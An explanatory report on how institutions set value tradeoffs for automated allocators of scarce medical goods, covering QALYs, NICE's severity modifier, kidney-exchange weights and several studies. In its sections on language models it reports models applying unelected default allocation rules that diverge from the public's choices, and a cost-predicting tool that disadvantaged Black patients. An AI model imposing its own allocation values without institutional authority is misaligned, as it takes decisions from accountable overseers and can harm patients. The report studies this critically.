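# How public institutions can set the value tradeoffs of AI systems that ration scarce goods

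## What must an AI system that rations scarce goods be told?

Rationing means sharing out a good when there is too little for everyone with a reasonable claim to it. Hospitals ration intensive-care beds, transplant networks ration donor organs, and public health systems ration money by paying for some treatments and not others. An automated allocator is a computer system that decides who receives such a good or ranks the candidates for it. It needs a specification, which is a statement of objectives, weights and limits exact enough for engineers to build and test the system. The hardest part of a specification is usually its value tradeoffs, which set how much of one valued thing, such as total years of life, the system may give up to gain a given amount of another, such as help for the people who are worst off.

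### One bed, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Nora is 30 and has a chronic lung disease. Walter is 60 and was healthy until last week. Their doctors agree on every figure below.

| | Nora, 30 | Walter, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 90% | 80% |
| Further years of life, if the patient survives | 20 | 20 |
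| Expected life-years gained from the bed | 8 | 12 |

If the hospital gives one point per expected life-year gained, Walter gets the bed, 12 points to 8. If it also thinks that people who have had less life have a stronger claim, it might add a point for every five years a patient is under 80. Nora then gains 10 points and Walter gains 4, so she leads 18 to 16. If the hospital also gives some priority to the sicker patient, at one point for each ten percentage points of risk of dying without the bed, Nora gains 5 and Walter gains 8, which puts him ahead again, 24 to 23.

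None of these rules is silly, and the medical facts never moved. The last result is also fragile, because with a severity weight below two-thirds of a point Nora would keep the bed. No blood test or survival model could show whether the right weight is 0.6 or 0.7. (One might object that the severity points count Walter's danger twice, since a high risk of death without the bed already raises the life-years gained from it. They do, and whether they should is another question about values.)

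### What data can supply

An automated allocator can estimate survival, length of stay and cost from past records, but it must be told the objective, the weights, the limits (such as never counting race) and the rule for ties, because it cannot get these from the records. The computer scientist Sanmay Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, divides the design of such systems similarly. Designers must define a good outcome, predict how each person would fare under each possible allocation, search for the best allocation within the limits of fairness, and ask how people will change their behaviour in response. Machine learning is an obvious tool for the prediction. It can also help people express their views about good outcomes, but the views themselves must come from people.

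The line between facts and values is blurry because someone must choose what to predict. Survival to discharge and survival for five years are both medical facts, but patients can rank differently on each. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) point out that the main criteria can't settle a tie, so a tie-break needs its own justification. Ties can be very common. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, simulated six rationing rules on 3,707 real admissions of ventilated patients in a New York hospital system. New York's 2015 guidelines sort patients into three tiers by an organ failure score and break ties by lottery. 86% of the admissions belonged in the top tier, so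 in about three of every four random pairs, both patients shared a tier and the lottery chose between them.

The same simulation shows what data can settle. With one ventilator for every two patients, Herington and colleagues found no conflict between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years, though ethicists often assume there is one. Per thousand patients, ranking by ten-year age bands saved about 29 more lives and 3,400 more life-years than a lottery, while New York's rule saved about 13 more lives and 416 more life-years. The weight an institution gave to lives against life-years would therefore have hardly mattered there. The result may not hold elsewhere, because the simulation assumed that everyone without a ventilator died and covered only one hospital system during COVID-19. The simulation did find a different conflict, in that the rules that saved more lives overall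 also tended to produce larger inequalities in lives saved between racial and ethnic groups.

### QALYs, prices and what other patients lose

A doctor can compare Nora with Walter directly, but a health system choosing between a cancer drug and a treatment for depression needs a common unit. Most rich countries use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year in full health or an equivalent mix of length and quality of life. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives an example in a 2026 briefing. A woman with a long-term illness has a quality of life of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death, and would live three more years. A new treatment would raise her quality of life to 0.97 and let her live five. To add a price, suppose the treatment costs £60,400 more than her existing care and the payer's threshold is £30,000 per QALY.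 These figures are enough for the four basic calculations.

- QALYs gained: (0.97 × 5) − (0.61 × 3) = 4.85 − 1.83 = 3.02.
- Incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs: £60,400 ÷ 3.02 = £20,000 per QALY.
- Cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per QALY at which the payer normally funds a treatment: £20,000 is below £30,000, so the payer funds it.
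- Opportunity cost, the benefit other people lose because the money went here: £60,400 ÷ £30,000 = 2.01 QALYs.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on what England's health service should fund. It calls the gain minus the loss the net health benefit, which here is 3.02 − 2.01, or about one QALY.

That last sum is only as accurate as the threshold. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that a threshold set as policy may not reflect the health that the money would have bought elsewhere. If the health service could have bought a QALY for £15,000, other patients lose about four QALYs when it funds the treatment, and the population becomes less healthy. An automated allocator given the official threshold would still approve the treatment.

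The quality scores also depend on value judgments. In England they come from a questionnaire on topics such as mobility, pain and anxiety. A formula based on the general public's views of different health states converts the answers into one number. Persad and colleagues cite a British score of 0.85 for moderately impaired mobility, which makes ten years in that state worth 8.5 healthy ones. They object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair might reasonably value another year as much as anyone else does.

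### Principles for choosing

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) add up health regardless of who receives it. Persad and colleagues evaluated each of eight simple principles proposed for allocating scarce treatments.

| Underlying value | Principle | Who comes first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Whoever the draw picks | Include |
| | First-come, first-served | Whoever arrived earliest | Exclude |
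| Favouring the worst-off | Sickest first | Those with the worst prospects if untreated | Exclude |
| | Youngest first | Those who have had the least life | Include |
| Maximising benefit | Most lives saved | Whichever group yields the most survivors | Include |
| | Prognosis | Those who would gain the most life-years | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | Those whose work protects others | Only in some emergencies |
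| | Reciprocity | Those who made sacrifices, such as past organ donors | Only for serious, irreplaceable sacrifices |

They judge each principle by whether it leaves out something relevant or includes something irrelevant. A lottery ignores the difference between gaining 40 years and gaining four months, but other principles in a larger system can make up for that. First-come, first-served favors people who are well informed and can travel quickly, and adding other principles doesn't remove that bias. Their case against treating the sickest first is more contentious and depends on scarcity persisting. If organs will always be short, giving a liver to today's sickest patient takes it from someone who is healthier now and may be worse off later. Das argues that passing over the sickest patients may improve overall outcomes but also creates a feeling that society could abandon anyone, which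 many people count as a harm in itself. Many working systems, including NICE's, do give weight to severity.

The system that Persad and colleagues recommend combines the included principles and gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. Critics call this ageist. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone passes through every age, so priority for the young does not set one kind of person above another as priority by race would. Their system would not settle the case of Nora and Walter, because Nora is younger, Walter has the better prognosis, and the system does not specify how to weigh age against prognosis. They acknowledge the same problem in a case of their own, in which a hospital can save either one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead or three 70-year-olds with ten years each. They describe the proposal as "not an algorithm, but a framework", so an automated allocator could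 not run on it without a rule for weighing the principles.

### Daniels's unsolved problems

In *Rationing fairly* (1996), Norman Daniels thought that moral philosophy was not ready to supply the missing numbers. Health care, unlike money, often can't be divided (two patients can't share one heart transplant), so rationing leaves some people who have good claims with nothing. Daniels named four problems that philosophers did not know how to solve, and discussed them at more length in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* (1998).

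An AI system that rations scarce goods must be told how to weigh best outcomes against fair chances. Suppose Alice and Betty will each die within a week without a transplant, and only one organ is available. With it, Alice would live two years and Betty 20. Maximising benefit gives the organ to Betty, but Alice can fairly ask why she should give up her only chance because someone else would live longer. The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a weighted lottery that would give Alice a one-in-ten chance. Daniels saw some merit in this, provided that people agreed on the odds through deliberation and did not pretend that their intuitions supplied exact numbers.

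The system must also be told how much priority to give the worst-off. When Daniels and others informally polled students and health professionals, one very small minority wanted to maximise total benefit however it was distributed, and another wanted to help the worst-off whatever the loss in total benefit. Everyone else fell in between, and they differed widely in how much benefit they would sacrifice. Daniels suspected that these differences come from people's wider moral outlooks. If so, further discussion of cases may never remove them.

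Aggregation is the question of when many small benefits outweigh a few large ones. A thousand QALYs could be one each for 1,000 people or 20 each for 50 people, and the total is the same either way. Frances Kamm, another philosopher, suggested that some benefits are too minor for any number of them to outweigh a life, while larger ones might add up. Nobody is morally required to sacrifice an arm to save a stranger's life, so perhaps saving enough arms could outweigh saving one life. Daniels found this helpful but far from sufficient for real decisions.

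The last problem is when to rely on democratic process. Erik Nord, a Norwegian researcher, had developed surveys that ask people directly how many outcomes of one kind are worth a given number of another. The answers shift with the number the interviewer mentions first, and in Norway they varied with party affiliation. Daniels worried more that a survey average treats a moral conviction like a taste. Voting is a fine way for a large group to choose between vanilla and chocolate, but people who lose a vote about whose life to save are owed reasons they can at least recognise as relevant.

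Daniels concluded from this that measures like the QALY should inform deliberation but never replace it, even if someone built better moral weights into them. Automated allocators fit awkwardly with this conclusion because they apply weights without deliberating about each case. It does not rule them out, since people could deliberate over the weights beforehand and reconsider them later, but it is a reason not to simply survey the public and treat the average answer as final.

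### Local justice

Institutions have always rationed scarce goods without a settled philosophical theory of how to do it. In *Local Justice* (1992), the social theorist Jon Elster studied how transplant teams, universities, draft boards and employers choose who gets a scarce good or bears a necessary burden, a practice he calls "local justice". The principles he lists include lotteries, waiting time, status, need, efficiency and past contribution. According to Pies and Viebranz (2007), in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*, he called mixed principles the "virtually exceptionless rule". A typical mixture is a points system, which weights several criteria and adds them up. Such rules fit neither pure efficiency nor pure equality, and even "efficiency" has to be defined. For a kidney, it might mean the lowest risk of rejection, the most years off dialysis (which favours the young)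 or the lowest cost of treatment (which favours people who can return to paid work).

Das brought this work to computer science by expressing three common principles in terms of a single measure of welfare. An institution can favour whoever has the least before the allocation, whoever will have the most after it, or whoever gains the most from it. If the measure is expected remaining years of life, the bed would take Nora from 10 to 18 and Walter from 4 to 16. The first and third principles favour Walter, and the second favours Nora. The choice of patient can therefore depend on which principle the institution adopts, even before it considers age or severity separately.

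Elster described what institutions do, which is not necessarily worth copying. Pies and Viebranz retell his example of Yale in the 1920s, which sought geographical diversity among its students partly to admit fewer Jews. A system trained on those admissions would have learned the prejudice along with the rule. Rules also change how people behave. In *Local Justice*, a review of Elster's book, Roth (1993) mentions doctors who put fetuses on transplant waiting lists to build up their waiting time, which forced a revision of the rules.

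Most designers of allocation algorithms have not addressed these questions. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that used algorithms to allocate resources to individuals and found that only about a third considered ethical issues in choosing what to optimise.

Some public institutions have had to choose openly how to ration scarce goods. NICE decides which treatments the health service in England should fund for everyone with a given condition. In Oregon, a state commission ranked treatments to decide what Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover. Triage protocols in states such as New York, Maryland and Colorado set out which critically ill patients would get a ventilator if there were too few. In the United States, a points total called the composite allocation score ranks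 people waiting for a donor lung. Citizen panels usually only advise the bodies that make such decisions.

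## What values do AI systems apply if no institution supplies them?

An automated allocator makes value tradeoffs even when no public institution has decided what they should be, because any ranking of patients gives some considerations more weight than others. These tradeoffs may come from the outcome a company trained its model to predict, from tendencies a language model picked up in training, or from survey answers about imaginary patients.

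### A tool that predicted cost

By the late 2010s, many US health systems ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional appointments. The programmes were expensive, so health systems used commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) analysed one widely used tool at a large academic hospital.

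The study used the tool's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, than White patients to get the same score.

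The disparity arose because the tool was designed to predict the cost of each patient's care. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because access to care is unequal. In this hospital's records, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

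Nobody had decided that a Black patient's illness should count for less. The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how each patient would do both with and without the extra help. They assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and the developers then used future cost as a proxy for need. The paper mainly criticises the use of cost, but treating need as if it were benefit is also a value judgement, at least when the neediest patients are not those who would benefit most. A patient with advanced disease may need help more than anyone and gain little from it, so even a tool that predicted illness perfectly could put need ahead of benefit without anyone having chosen that.

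Researchers call this kind of error "label bias", in which the outcome a model learns to predict (its label) differs systematically from the outcome that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the cost tool as a well-known case and reanalyses it to see how the choice of risk factors matters. Obermeyer's team developed a corrected version of the tool, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. The article notes that the original finding covers one algorithm at one medical centre.

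Cost prediction is still used elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes the formula that Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, uses to pay the private Medicare Advantage plans that cover more than half of its members. The formula predicts each plan member's spending from demographic details and diagnoses. Predicting cost is a more natural aim here because the formula doesn't choose patients. Still, a formula fitted to past spending can underpay plans for covering people whom doctors have undertreated.

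A designer can also state the tradeoffs openly without having authority to set them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. The simulation scored each allocation by how much it lowered patients' risk, weighted by severity, with a penalty for leaving out severe cases. A policy designed to maximise that kind of score scored 18–25% higher than a simple risk threshold. Ferzana chose the weights, so this is an improvement only for someone who accepts them. A hospital could at least dispute these weights because they are visible, whereas researchers uncovered the cost tool's weights only because they obtained unusually good data.

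### What language models choose by default

Doctors are starting to use general-purpose language models for diagnosis and treatment advice, and patients consult them directly, so the models' default choices could affect who gets treated, even though nobody built them to allocate kidneys. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 14 choices that people had faced in an earlier survey. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and were described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine choices varied a single attribute, and five set attributes against each other.

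The researchers ran the full set 60 times on each model. Across the 14 choices, the less popular patient got 17% of people's votes, but only 0.24% (Llama 3.3) to 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of a model's answers. Dickerson and colleagues answer the objection that 60 runs of one model ought to vary less than 60 different people by pointing out, correctly, that a hospital using a single model would get that model's answers repeatedly. But this doesn't mean the model should vary more. If 83% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 17% to the other, an allocator that copied those proportions would be running a lottery weighted by opinion, which perhaps none of those people would want.

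Which patients the models chose matters more than how consistently they chose. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the one with fewer. In another test with eight types of patient, every model agreed with people about the top two types and the bottom two, but many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while people generally did the reverse. Whatever else differed, DeepSeek's models picked the younger patient and Llama 3.3 picked the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. A hospital that replaced one of these models with another would change its rationing policy, probably without noticing.

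Most models also chose the patient most people had rejected in several pairs that an earlier study had designed to be controversial. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and to how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely chose it, whatever the wording, but people chose it fairly often.

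GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence about the models that hospitals could use today. A later study, mostly of newer models, found far more random choice, at least in one setting.

### Patients who share the blame

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven were run both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs but has stopped and is unlikely to relapse. Patient A has no such history. Both have the same prospect of recovery and the same life expectancy. The respondent can choose Patient A, choose Patient B or decide randomly.

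In an earlier study of the same scenario, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B and the rest decided randomly. Most model configurations decided randomly nearly every time. Models with reasoning switched on chose Patient A in 9.4% of responses, compared with 24.7% for models without it.

The models did not treat Patient B as blameless. In a companion scenario they rated B's responsibility for the harmful habit at 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42 for people. But they rated it more unfair to decide who gets the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment-consequence gap. The name could suggest that the models contradict themselves, and they don't. A person can hold that someone caused their own illness and also that this is no reason to let them die, and the models' answers fit that view. So did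 most of the reasoning text in the relevant cases, which first acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside in the name of fairness. (Such text is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer.)

The models were also more sensitive than people to whether B could have known the risks. When the scenario said B had no easy access to the information, people's ratings of B's responsibility and fault barely changed, while the models' ratings fell sharply. Among models without reasoning, the share of choices for Patient A dropped from 37.4% to 12.6%.

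It is unclear why these models decided randomly so often when those Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues reran the question with wordings such as "flip a coin" and got the same result, so the wording is not the reason. They point out that their two patients are otherwise identical and that the habit no longer affects the medical outlook. The patients' similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Dickerson's models also saw pairs who differed in only one respect. The equal medical outlook seems a better explanation, since drinking might otherwise suggest a worse transplant result. Most of Hosseini's models were also newer, which may be part of the explanation, though both studies included Llama 3.3.

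Random choice was not universal either. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B, whom almost no humans chose, in about a fifth of its responses. Newer models have already replaced several of those tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and may not share their defaults.

### Weights from pairwise choices

Designers can ask people to choose between patients and calculate weights from the answers, instead of accepting a model's defaults. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) develops a complete four-step method for doing this in kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. Suppose two patients with blood type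 B each have a type A donor, and a single type A patient has a type B donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and maximising transplants doesn't determine which one.

1. Choose the attributes. 100 people recruited online each named four things that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept the three most popular: age, health behaviour and general health. They gave each one two values, which made eight types of patient.
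2. Collect pairwise choices. Another 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.
3. Fit a score to each type with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. The chance that a respondent picks patient *i* over patient *j* is *i*'s score divided by the sum of both scores. If 63 of 100 people pick Ann over Ben, 72 pick Ann over Carl and 58 pick Ben over Carl, the best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. These predict 64, 71 and 59, which is close but not exact.
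4. Break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches again among the solutions that reach this number and picks the one with the highest total score.

The table gives the results, together with a set of evenly spaced weights that the researchers tried as a comparison.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of choices won | Fitted score | Evenly spaced weight |
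|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
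| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

In simulations of five years of matching, the software found a donor for about 62% of patients whether or not it used the scores. With the scores, it matched the top-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. Replacing the fitted scores with the evenly spaced weights changed very little, so little besides the order of the patient types mattered for breaking ties.

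The sizes of the scores would matter a great deal if an allocator used them to choose between groups of different sizes. The fitted scores make one patient of the top type worth about 360 of the bottom type, while the evenly spaced weights make two patients of any type outweigh one of any other. Freedman and colleagues kept the scores out of such decisions because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes. I think there is a more basic problem, which is that a Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people pick one patient over another. People can agree almost unanimously for a very slight reason, so the ratio of two scores isn't an exchange rate between lives.

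The method also leaves designers with more influence than its name suggests. The researchers excluded dependents, an attribute 18 people had named, because support dropped off after the third attribute. They admit that mentioning age as an example in the question probably pushed people towards it. They present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and surgeons. For the US lung score, members of the transplant community made the pairwise comparisons. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), objects to pooling everyone's answers, because a single set of scores assumes that people want roughly the same thing and the respondents varied greatly.

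### Coin flips and changed minds

Pairwise surveys usually force people to choose, which can make them appear to have preferences they don't hold. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to make 15 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, and the more popular patient got 83% of their votes. The other group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time. If people flipped a coin only because the patients seemed equal, then ignoring the flips, or counting each as half a vote for either patient, should give 83% again. Ignoring them instead gives 89%, and splitting them gives 77%.

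In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for why people flip a coin, including that the patients are too similar, that both deserve the kidney, and that each is better in some way. No single explanation fitted everyone. In one example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people would rather flip a coin, but when forced to choose, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker. An allocator trained on the forced answers would treat one extra drink a week as a reason to deny someone a kidney.

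People also change their answers when a question is repeated. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, answers to easy pairs stayed the same more than 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, 12–14% of answers differed from the person's usual one, and only five people never changed an answer to any repeated pair. People took longer over the answers that differed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the cause. The changes were most common when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own weights.

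Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed more often when the pair involved more tradeoffs, and those are the pairs on which designers most need guidance. Models trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group whose answers changed most than for the group whose answers changed least.

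Some people in the study relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, so a designer has to decide which of their answers to use. The early answers are better if people were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what they cared about. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues argue for collecting people's reasons as well. Interviews can provide some of those reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) discussed kidney allocation choices with 20 people. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. Seventeen wanted any use of AI here to be cautious, with substantial human oversight.

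These difficulties carry over to language models. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices from each. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, on forced choices from 58% to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree. It also brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependents closer to people's. Training was less successful with indecision. The models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict answers that people might change a week later.

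### Is matching the majority enough?

There is a reasonable case for treating agreement with people as the goal. Freedman and colleagues point out that programming an ethical theory into a computer means choosing one, that ethicists disagree about which is right, and that most theories are too vague to implement. Asking people avoids favoring one philosopher's view and gives engineers something to measure. It also seems odd to object when an allocator that serves the public decides as the public would.

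The case of the two kidney patients is a reason to doubt this. A model trained to match the majority would learn to give the kidney to Patient A. Since the patients' prospects are equal, only blame, or something close to it, could justify that choice. Blame is not among the eight allocation principles that Persad and colleagues assessed, and Hosseini and colleagues say there is no consensus that it should count. A doctor who holds that patients with equal need and equal prospects deserve equal chances would side with the models over the majority. Similarly, if responsibility depends on informed choice, the models were right to hold patients who didn't know the risks less responsible, and training the models on people's answers would make their judgments worse.

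A defender of the majority could answer that considered opinion should count, and that a survey of quick reactions doesn't measure it. People who heard from addiction specialists and former patients might drop the penalty for past drinking, or they might keep it. That is a fair answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that matching the survey is enough, because someone has to decide what information people should hear and which of their answers to use.

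It also doesn't follow that hospitals should trust the models' defaults. Equal chances may be the better rule, but no institution adopted it for these systems, and Llama 4 Scout would have applied the opposite rule. A developer could also accidentally change the rule in the next release. The two-thirds of people who favoured Patient A would have good reason to ask who overruled them, and a hospital that relied on the default could not name anyone who had made that decision.

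Someone therefore still has to choose the standard before anyone can test a model against it. If a transplant authority rules that past behaviour must not count once prognosis is equal, then choosing Patient A 9.4% of the time is a small failure rate, and matching the public's 67.6% would be a severe failure. If it rules that past behaviour may count, the models that nearly always decide randomly need correcting instead.

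## How do health technology assessment bodies weigh cost against need?

A health technology assessment (HTA) body is a public agency that advises on or decides which treatments a health system should fund. NICE, the HTA body for England, judges a new treatment mainly by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It uses a published table to give extra weight to severe illness and leaves most other considerations to committees.

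### The appraisal of lecanemab

Lecanemab is an Eisai drug for people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. NICE appraised it at about the same time as donanemab, a similar drug from Lilly.

Under NICE's manual (2022, last updated in March 2026), the drug company first submits its trial evidence, usually with a computer model that estimates the costs and QALYs of the new drug and of existing care. An external assessment group then looks for weaknesses in the evidence and can vary the model's assumptions to see how the result changes. Doctors and patient groups can submit evidence too. An independent committee considers all of this and decides whether to recommend the drug.

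NICE rejected both drugs in June 2025, after a third round of appraisal. It said the trials had found only small benefits, there was no long-term evidence, and the drugs would cost so much that they could displace other essential care.

Companies and patient groups can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unlawfully, unreasonably or by an unfair procedure, but not simply because they think the committee made the wrong decision (Charlton and DiStefano, *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, 2024). The manufacturers of lecanemab and donanemab both appealed. The panel that heard Lilly's appeal on donanemab on 14 January 2026 included a non-executive director of NICE and an industry representative (NICE, *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*). The panels upheld several grounds in both cases, and NICE had to reconsider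 its decisions (Alzheimer Europe, *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals*, 2026).

One dispute was over how much caring for someone with Alzheimer's affects the carer. Eisai told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the panel thought NICE had "grossly under-estimated" this effect (*NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab*). NICE appraisals have seldom included carers' quality of life. A 2019 review, cited by Wailoo (2024) in *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide to NICE's severity calculations, found that only 12 of 422 appraisals had done so, and eight of those were for multiple sclerosis.

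According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*, by 29 July 2026 Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions and was discussing price with NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS). Lilly had not yet accepted them. If NICE recommends a drug, the NHS must by law fund it, normally within three months. A company can often turn a rejection into an approval by lowering its price, so the threshold affects what companies charge as well as which drugs patients get.

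### The severity modifier

Suppose a new treatment costs £60,000 more than existing care and brings two more QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. NICE normally recommends treatments that cost less than £25,000 per QALY and wants further reasons to recommend those between £25,000 and £35,000 (£20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026), so it would want further reasons for this one. If the condition is severe, however, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 before calculating the cost per QALY.

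| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Cost per weighted QALY in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 | £30,000 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 | £25,000 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 | About £17,650 |

Both measures of severity compare patients on existing care with people of the same age and sex in the general population. Absolute shortfall is the number of future QALYs that patients lose because of the condition. Proportional shortfall is that loss divided by the QALYs they would have had without it. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. It also discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so a QALY ten years from now counts as about 0.71 of a QALY today.

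In Wailoo's example, the patients are 62 on average and a third are women. Similar people in the general population can expect 11.96 discounted QALYs, while the patients can expect 6.03. Their absolute shortfall is 11.96 − 6.03 = 5.93, and their proportional shortfall is 5.93 ÷ 11.96 = 0.50. Both are well below the cut-offs, so the weight is 1, although these patients have lost half of their remaining healthy life.

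NICE's severity calculation counts only future health, so the years of health already lost by someone ill since childhood do not raise the weight given to their treatment. Better existing care lowers the weight, because patients then lose less future health to their condition. Approving one drug for a severe condition can therefore make it harder for the next drug to qualify for extra weight.

### Young patients, old patients and cut-offs

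The two measures treat age very differently. *Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy Norms for the English Population* (McNamara, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a woman of 20 can expect 21.57 discounted QALYs and a woman of 70 can expect 9.25. The table shows how each measure changes if a condition takes the same share of each woman's future health.

| Share of future QALYs lost | Woman of 20: QALYs lost | Her weight | Woman of 70: QALYs lost | Her weight |
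|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.9 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 90% | 19.4 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 96% | 20.7 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 1.7 |

The older woman has fewer than 12 QALYs to lose, so she can't reach an absolute shortfall of 12 unless her condition is so bad that its quality score is below zero. She can get extra weight only through the proportional measure. McNamara and colleagues note that Norway uses only absolute shortfall and the Netherlands only proportional shortfall. With NICE's cut-offs, the Norwegian measure would never give the 70-year-old woman extra weight, while the Dutch measure would always give the two women the same weight.

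Absolute shortfall fits the view that it is worse to lose 50 years than five, which is close to the "youngest first" principle that Persad and colleagues accepted. Proportional shortfall fits the view that everyone's remaining life matters equally to them, however long it is. NICE avoids choosing between these views by taking the higher weight, but the compromise isn't neutral. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues calculate in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that up to the age of 55, anyone who qualifies for a weight of 1.2 through proportional shortfall would already qualify through absolute shortfall. In the past decisions they examined, every group with an absolute shortfall above 18 had a starting age below 20.

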